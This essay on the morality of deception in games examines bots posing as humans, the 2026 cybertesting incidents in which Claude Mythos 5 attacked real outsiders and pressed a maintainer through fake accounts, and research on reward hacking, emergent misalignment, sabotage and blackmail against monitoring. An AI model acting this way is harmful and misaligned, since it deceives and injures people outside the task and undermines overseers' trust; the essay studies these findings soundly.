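Suppose a site allows programs to play but does not say which accounts they use. Ben loses money to one that almost nobody can beat. De Lugo would make its operator return the money. Ballerini would tell Ben to blame his own rashness for playing a stranger without asking how good the stranger was.

Ben could play the program for months and still think he is the better player. Suppose it wins an average of 5 big blinds from him per 100 hands, and luck typically moves the result by 90 in either direction. Over 10,000 hands, his average loss grows 100-fold to 500 big blinds, while the typical effect of luck grows only tenfold, to 90 × √100 = 900. He therefore still has about a 29 percent chance of being ahead.

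This would also be true if he were playing a human professional. But a professional has little reason to play for tiny stakes, since he could earn more elsewhere, while a program can play at hundreds of low-stakes tables at once. Ballerini's presumption that a player accepts the risk of meeting someone better is reasonable for the opponents a player could expect at such a table, but it is harder to apply to a program like Libratus at a beginners' table. García's duty to disclose a large advantage fits this case well, and the operator could fulfil it by putting a label next to the account's name.

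CICERO's skill is less of a problem, since at least one regular player in the league did better, and anyone who joins a league accepts the risk of meeting a player that good. Any complaint from CICERO's opponents must therefore be that they were playing a machine.

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a supposed chess-playing automaton, later known as the Turk, at the court in Vienna, with a strong human player hidden inside. The Turk's opponents were wrong about what they were playing, but they saw every move and had a fair game. They could complain that Kempelen had deceived them, but hardly that they had lost unjustly.

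Catholic marriage law similarly distinguishes a mistake about the person from a mistake about one of the person's qualities. A man who marries the wrong twin by mistake is not married to her, but a man who wrongly thought his bride was rich usually is still married. For a chess player who only wants strong opposition, whether the opponent is human may be just a quality. In a Diplomacy league, it is closer to the substance of the agreement, because players spend two hours deciding whom to trust and may have come partly for human company.

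The players had agreed not to know which person was playing France, but this did not mean they had agreed that France might be played by a program. Meta could still appeal to their agreement to anonymity, since the site hid usernames so that nobody would suffer for his reputation, and hiding which player was a program protected it in the same way.

### Posing as a person in Church teaching and law

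The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* states that "misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided" and that doing so for fraud is a grave wrong that could erode social trust. It also condemns using AI to deceive in education and in human relationships. It does not discuss games or make an exception for them.

The poker bots are close to the fraud that the Vatican has in mind. CICERO is a harder case, because in most of its games it made no claims about itself. Its silence could be called concealment, like a general's silence about an ambush, although the other players had an ordinary reason to assume that they were talking to people, and Meta was relying on that assumption. CICERO plainly misrepresented itself when it mentioned a girlfriend.

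In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the 2026 World Day of Social Communications, Leo XIV (2026) observed that people on social media find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with humans or bots. He granted that a chatbot's imitation of human feeling can be entertaining but called it deceptive too, particularly for the most vulnerable. He asked developers to be open about how they design their systems, so that users can give informed consent.

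The Vatican also complains that people who work on AI blur the difference between a person and a tool by describing AI in human terms. Meta's public page about CICERO, for example, introduces a video about the program's "patience, focus and empathy". The Vatican denies that any AI application can feel empathy. The video does not hide that CICERO is a program, so any confusion it causes is about what programs are like.

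Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

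Aquinas drew nearly the same line between obvious and hidden flaws in goods for sale. A program that plays under the name "Practice Bot" is like his example of a one-eyed horse, whose flaw the buyer can see. A program that plays under an ordinary username and chats about its evening has a hidden flaw, at least for someone who wanted a human opponent.

It is unclear whether the Act would have covered CICERO. It exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but a related exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. California's bot law is narrower, applying only to bots that mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Brown and colleagues mentioned disclosure in "commercial or political applications" as a safeguard worth further research, but an unpaid game of Diplomacy is not commercial or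 political. Article 50 applies beyond sales and elections, so a company that offered the public in Europe a Diplomacy player today without disclosing that it was an AI would probably break it. The rule will have less effect on poker bots, because their makers already hide from the sites.

### Programs that treat outsiders as part of an exercise

People who did not know they were playing a machine had at least joined a game. In 2026, several AI agents that were supposed to attack only simulated targets during tests attacked real people and companies that had no part in the tests.

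In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents involving its Claude models. A partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

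Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic at first took this to explain the attacks. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue the task.

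A similar incident happened at UK AISI in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as they usually did, and had turned off the safeguards against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

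The maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to be deceived, so no defense based on the rules of a game applies. If he had been part of the simulation, the fake accounts would have deceived nobody. If a person had set up those accounts knowing that he was real and had not agreed, even Austriaco would have to call their messages lies.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. They restarted it just before it submitted the code and had another program simulate the results of its actions, so it could harm no one. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would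 be harmful and out of bounds. Yet the edits did not make it attack less often, and with all 16 in place it carried on in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons of this kind than any other model in the study, but six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

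Two of Aquinas's examples about ignorance are relevant to the replay. In one, a man takes proper care, shoots an arrow and kills a passer-by he could not have known was there. He does not kill willingly, since he would not have shot if he had known. In the other, a man shoots what he thinks is a stag and kills his enemy, whom he would gladly have killed. His ignorance does not show that he acted against his will, because he would have shot even if he had known.

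If a person had acted as Mythos 5 did, the replay would put him closer to the second man. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, is a milder case. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Aquinas also describes a man who prefers not to find out, so that he has an excuse to keep sinning. This resembles the "motivated reasoning" that Järviniemi and colleagues suspect in Mythos 5, though someone who thinks programs have no will can accept the comparison only as a description of behavior.

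This evidence is limited because the replay was a simulation, so a model that suspected as much was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it suspected this too often. In Anthropic's own reruns of the earlier incident, Mythos 5 stopped when it received unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but it needed far more evidence than a careful person would before leaving strangers alone.

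The testers had a duty to keep outsiders out of the exercise, whatever one concludes about the model. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. CICERO's opponents had chosen to join a site where they could have read a notice. But the maintainer had not signed up for anything, and only the people running the test could have protected him.

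## Does practice at deceit spread beyond the game?

Suppose Anna plays cards every week with people who know the rules, can afford their losses and know they are playing a human being. Her bluffs do not wrong them, but after years of persuading people that a bad hand is a good one, she may find it easier to mislead her employer or her husband.

### How acts become habits

In question 51 of the *Summa*'s treatment of human action, Aquinas explains how habits form. He follows Aristotle, who observed that a stone never gets used to rising, however often someone throws it into the air. People do get used to things, because reason directs their desires, and desires often directed one way become disposed to go that way again. One act is rarely enough to form a habit, since desires can go in many directions. A habit weakens if someone stops acting on it or does the opposite.

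In a later question Aquinas applies this to small sins. Someone who gets used to disregarding right order in minor matters becomes readier to disregard it in serious ones. A jocose lie may therefore be venial and still help to prepare a person for a mortal sin. Slater similarly warns in his encyclopedia article *Lying* that white lies "prepare the way for others of a darker hue". He thought it practically impossible to confine a habit of untruthfulness to harmless matters, because a person with that habit will sooner or later have something to gain by lying, and self-interest will then reinforce the habit.

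Both writers are discussing lies. If a silent bet asserts nothing, then Anna has not been practicing the lying that Slater warns about, even if she has bluffed this way a thousand times. Skalko, who counts false words in a game as lies, has more reason to worry about Anna's evenings of Cockroach Poker.

Still, the definition of a lie may not settle how bluffing affects Anna's character. A bluff and a lie both aim to make someone believe something false, and she may enjoy succeeding at either. Aquinas held that like acts produce like habits, but acts can be alike in some ways and not others. A surgeon regularly cuts people open without becoming more willing to stab anyone, though he does get used to the sight of blood. Anna may similarly stop blushing when she misleads people, and blushing may have helped keep her honest.

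Aristotle wrote that a man is a boaster because of his choice, not his capacity. Aquinas likewise thought that an art such as grammar gives a person the ability to do something well but not the will to use that ability well. Much of what a poker player learns is art in this sense. She learns to estimate what her opponent believes, to hide her excitement and to bluff at the right frequency. If she plays an equilibrium strategy, she might even let a random number decide when to bluff, which is nothing like being tempted to deceive a friend. On this view, poker would make her better at lying but no more inclined to lie.

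That answer is mostly convincing, but Slater's remark about interest still applies. A person who lies badly has a selfish reason to tell the truth, because people will catch her if she lies. Poker may remove that reason by making her a better liar, even if it does not change her character.

A well-known experiment gives Slater some support. In a 2016 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked volunteers to advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. When exaggerating earned the advisers money, they exaggerated more and more as the session went on. The researchers scanned some of the volunteers' brains and found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to the exaggerations over time.

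The partner in that experiment had not agreed to be misled, and the lying grew within a single task. The experiment is evidence that lying makes more lying easier, but not that bluffing leads to lying. Comparing poker players with other people would not settle this, because people who enjoy fooling others may be more likely to take up poker. A better experiment would randomly assign beginners to several months of poker or chess and then give them all an unrelated chance to lie for money.

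### Spies, actors and card players

Catholic writers have mainly argued about this in connection with spies. In 2012 the Dominican Thomas Petri and Michael Wahl wrote about Live Action, an anti-abortion group whose members had used false identities to film staff at Planned Parenthood clinics. In a passage that Austriaco quotes, they allowed that the CIA and the National Security Agency may be necessary, but would not recommend either to a person "seeking to grow in virtue and holiness". Drexel Godfrey had made a similar argument about the moral damage of secret intelligence work in *Foreign Affairs* in 1978, and the Jesuit John Langan answered him three years later.

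Austriaco replies that spying is a vocation, suited only to people with the right traits, and cites Kevin Dutton's suggestion that the best spies are mildly psychopathic. He grants that John le Carré's novel *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* makes the work look corrupting, but contrasts it with the heroic memoirs of former CIA officers. He adds that surgeons, grief counselors and priests carry heavy psychological burdens, yet we don't tell people to avoid those professions. He also asks whether Petri and Wahl would discourage all Christians from acting, since actors speak falsehoods for a living and many seem unharmed by it.

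The novel and the memoirs are both poor evidence, because a novelist may need a ruined spy for his plot and a retired officer has good reason to present himself well. The point about psychopathic traits seems to weaken Austriaco's case, since someone who feels little guilt may deceive people for years without distress. But Petri and Wahl were worried about virtue, and such a person may be especially unlikely to notice that he is losing it.

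Actors are a better comparison. An actor says thousands of false sentences and his friends still trust him, so saying false things evidently need not corrupt the speaker. But unlike a spy, an actor isn't practicing deceit. Spies often deceive people who have come to trust them, as the double agent Garbo did with his German handlers.

Whether deceit spreads is partly a question about psychology. Deceiving his handlers may make a spy readier to deceive his wife, whether or not theologians count his letters as lies. Austriaco could answer that, by his account of speech, the spy asserts nothing and so cannot be forming a habit of lying, but this would not settle the psychological question.

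Anna is somewhere between an actor and a spy. Unlike an actor, she really deceives Ben, but he has agreed to it, and the deceit ends when they turn over the card. The people around an undercover agent may be unable to trust his word for months without a break. Aquinas thought that playing well includes knowing when to stop, and whether Anna can stop seems a more useful test of her character than how often she has bluffed. If her friends can still believe her when she says she has to catch a train, her deceit probably hasn't spread beyond the game.

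### One bad practice, many effects

Bluffing at poker could not make Libratus less honest elsewhere, because it only plays poker. CICERO could write sentences, but only to Diplomacy players. Deceit could spread beyond the game in a general-purpose language model, since the same model may play Werewolf with one user and answer another's questions about medicine.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that teaching such a model one bad practice could change its behavior on many other subjects. They trained GPT-4o on coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The trained model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means acting against the aims the developers intended the model to have.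 *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65 percent when the researchers worded the questions to resemble coding tasks.

Betley's team also ran a comparison that bears directly on games. They kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned on the original tests, even though it had practiced writing the same bad code.

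In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread from cheating. Their experiment went roughly as follows:

1. They told a model about some ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through invented documents. One trick ends the program before any test can fail.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The tricks worked on these tasks, and the model learned to use them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.
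3. They tested the model in unrelated situations. It sabotaged research on AI safety, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims.
4. They repeated the training with an added instruction that reward hacking was acceptable here. The model still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction in wider misalignment at 75 to 90 percent.

The added instruction resembles the moralists' idea of consent, because the developers, whom a false pass would fool, have said they don't mind. Anthropic has since used the method, known as *inoculation prompting*, in training Claude.

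Ordinary safety training removed less of the misalignment. After the Anthropic team trained the cheating model to behave well in conversations, the misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 percent of it remained on tests that required the model to carry out tasks.

### Other laboratories try it

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) confirmed both halves of the result on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems and altered the tests to require wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. Their measures of misalignment included deceiving a user without being asked, using blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and inventing a legal violation to get a colleague into trouble. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. When they told the model in its instructions that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior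 in this case", it cheated just as much but scored about the same on these measures as models that had never learned to cheat.

They then tried to give the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on some 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weak spots in tests. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this training. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Some of the difference was there before the cheating began, mostly on the blackmail test.

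A rule attached to the particular task therefore protected the model, but a general opinion that cheating is harmless did not. Ben has that kind of rule when someone reads out the rules of Cockroach Poker. An executive persuaded by Carr's essay that business in general is a game is closer to having only the general opinion.

Other attempts have found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider effects were uneven. One small model framed its colleague in 65 percent of trials, but its average rate of misbehavior across all the tests was 12.8 percent. The largest model barely changed. Telling a model that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting,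 gave no clear benefit. Runs with these prompts produced the highest rates on two of the tests, though the researchers made only one run with each prompt. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that reward hacking did not lead to egregious misalignment when training used only reinforcement learning. A model can evidently learn to cheat at one task without behaving worse in general, but nobody can yet reliably predict which models will do so.

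### Does permission explain the result?

Other experiments suggest a less flattering explanation than the idea that a model, like a person, is not harmed by doing what it has permission to do.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering other questions. In a second version, every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." That model later answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals. The researchers think that because the instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish, training did less to change its general behavior.

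They then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models still learned to write insecure code, but they were much less misaligned on other tasks.

This instruction limits the spread even though it calls the conduct evil and does not permit it. A moralist would expect the opposite, because someone who does what he believes is wicked surely harms his character more than someone who does what he believes is allowed. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models picked up less of a fault if their training instructions had openly asked for it. Anthropic's added sentence may therefore have worked largely because it made the cheating unsurprising, and only partly, if at all, because it made the cheating legitimate.

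An instruction can also hide bad behavior without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The models behaved well in ordinary conversation, as Betley's team had found with the same data. But when a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned, even though the note said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o, trained in the same way, showed very little of this misalignment.

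The same researchers also ran an experiment resembling a parlor game. They told one model to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, "as if playing a game", and to answer everything else accurately and helpfully. They then trained another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on the false answers, with the same instruction attached. Without the instruction, the trained model behaved normally. With it, 18.4 percent of the model's answers to questions that were not trivia, such as how to make money quickly, were misaligned, even though the instruction limited false answers to trivia.

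The figure fell to 3.1 percent when the training examples came from a model that reasoned before answering and the examples included that reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think this helped because the reasoning gave a reason for the wrong answer, for example that the user wanted one. That cannot be the whole explanation, since examples from the same model without the reasoning also lowered the figure, to 6.3 percent.

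People can show a similar pattern. Carr's executive may deceive whenever he sees a conversation as part of the game, and the comparison with poker lets him see any sale that way. He may still be honest with his family, so a friend who met him only at home would not find out about the deceit.

### Training a model to bluff

None of these experiments trained a model to win a game by deceiving other players. For a direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on Werewolf or Diplomacy and another, for just as long, on a game without deceit. They would then compare how honestly the two copies reported their work to a user, with and without reminders of the game. No published test of this kind from 2025 or 2026 has been found.

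Recent work on such games does not measure whether deceit spreads beyond them. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) trained models on hidden-role games like Werewolf. Rewarding only victory did not reliably make the models better players. Rewarding them for reading and influencing other players worked better, and people rated the resulting models more highly for strategy, persuasiveness and social usefulness. A model could improve on all three ratings and become either more or less honest with its users.

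*Four Bridges* (2026) examines whether models already tend to deceive when they start a game. Leading models played a new game in which some players had information that others lacked. Nobody told them to deceive, but every model did, at rates from 6 to 100 percent. The researchers suspect that the models acquired this tendency in training and expect it to appear in real work, where similar incentives are common. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't address whether playing a game makes models more deceptive elsewhere.

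Some evidence suggests that practice in saying false things spreads only weakly. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, had a mid-sized model, Qwen 2.5 32B, guess the sex of bloggers from their writing and argue for its answer. It was wrong 29 percent of the time. They trained some copies of the model on its correct arguments and others on false ones, then tested them on unrelated questions, including ones about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The two kinds of training had almost the same effect.

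To distinguish lies from wrong guesses, Africa and Pfau picked out 34 persuasive but false arguments and checked the model's internal activity for signs of the right answer. A simple detector could recover the right answer in 74 percent of these cases. Training the model on these arguments made it somewhat more evasive about the censored subjects but did not change its score on a test of lying under pressure. Telling the model that it was "playing the role of a deceiver" had no consistent effect.

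This is mildly reassuring about a model that invents definitions for Balderdash, but less so about one that plays Diplomacy. Africa and Pfau suggest that general dishonesty may require a stable role, repeated success at hiding things, and rewards that depend on the outcome. A model that learned Diplomacy by reinforcement learning could have all three.

Role-play experiments are closer to Austriaco's comparison with actors, and they suggest that playing a villain does affect a model. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes training Llama 3 8B on dialogue for fictional characters, with the villains' share ranging from none to half. As that share rose, the model played its parts better but scored worse on safety. Villainy may not be the only cause, since *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) found that even models trained to play Stephen Hawking became worse at refusing harmful requests. Both studies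 measured harmful content and refusals, not honesty, but they are a reason not to assume that a model can leave a part behind as easily as an actor does.

### Where habit and training differ

The experiments support part of the old argument about habit. Repeating an act can make a model more likely to do similar things, and the context of the act can affect how far this tendency spreads. Aquinas would not have been surprised by either finding, but he would have been surprised by how little some of the acts have in common.

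Tan and colleagues trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became misaligned. Such a taste does not lead a person to malice, but the researchers suggest that the model detected some ill intent in the answers it was trained on, perhaps because of associations learned from human writing. For Aquinas, a vice spreads because a person comes to want something more, or to care less about right order. In a model, bad behavior may spread through associations in its training text.

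Forbidding a behavior can also trigger it in a model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Some of the models gave their name as Hitler even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Anna might forget that a game has ended, but she would be unlikely to start bluffing because someone had asked her not to.

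Aquinas's account of trained animals offers a closer comparison than the card player. He thought that animals can acquire habits through human training, but he called these habits incomplete because an animal cannot decide whether to use what it has learned. Someone who agrees with the Vatican that programs have no will can describe a trained model in the same way. They can worry that what it has learned is dangerous without calling the model wicked, as they might with a badly trained guard dog.

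Anna can notice that she has begun to bluff her husband and stop, but a model's developers have to look for a similar change in the model themselves. The model's answers about its views are a poor guide, since Jose and Stastny's model was misaligned even though its answers about reward hacking were approving. Ordinary conversation may not reveal the change either. Developers who have trained a model to play Werewolf should also test it on serious questions that merely sound like part of a game.
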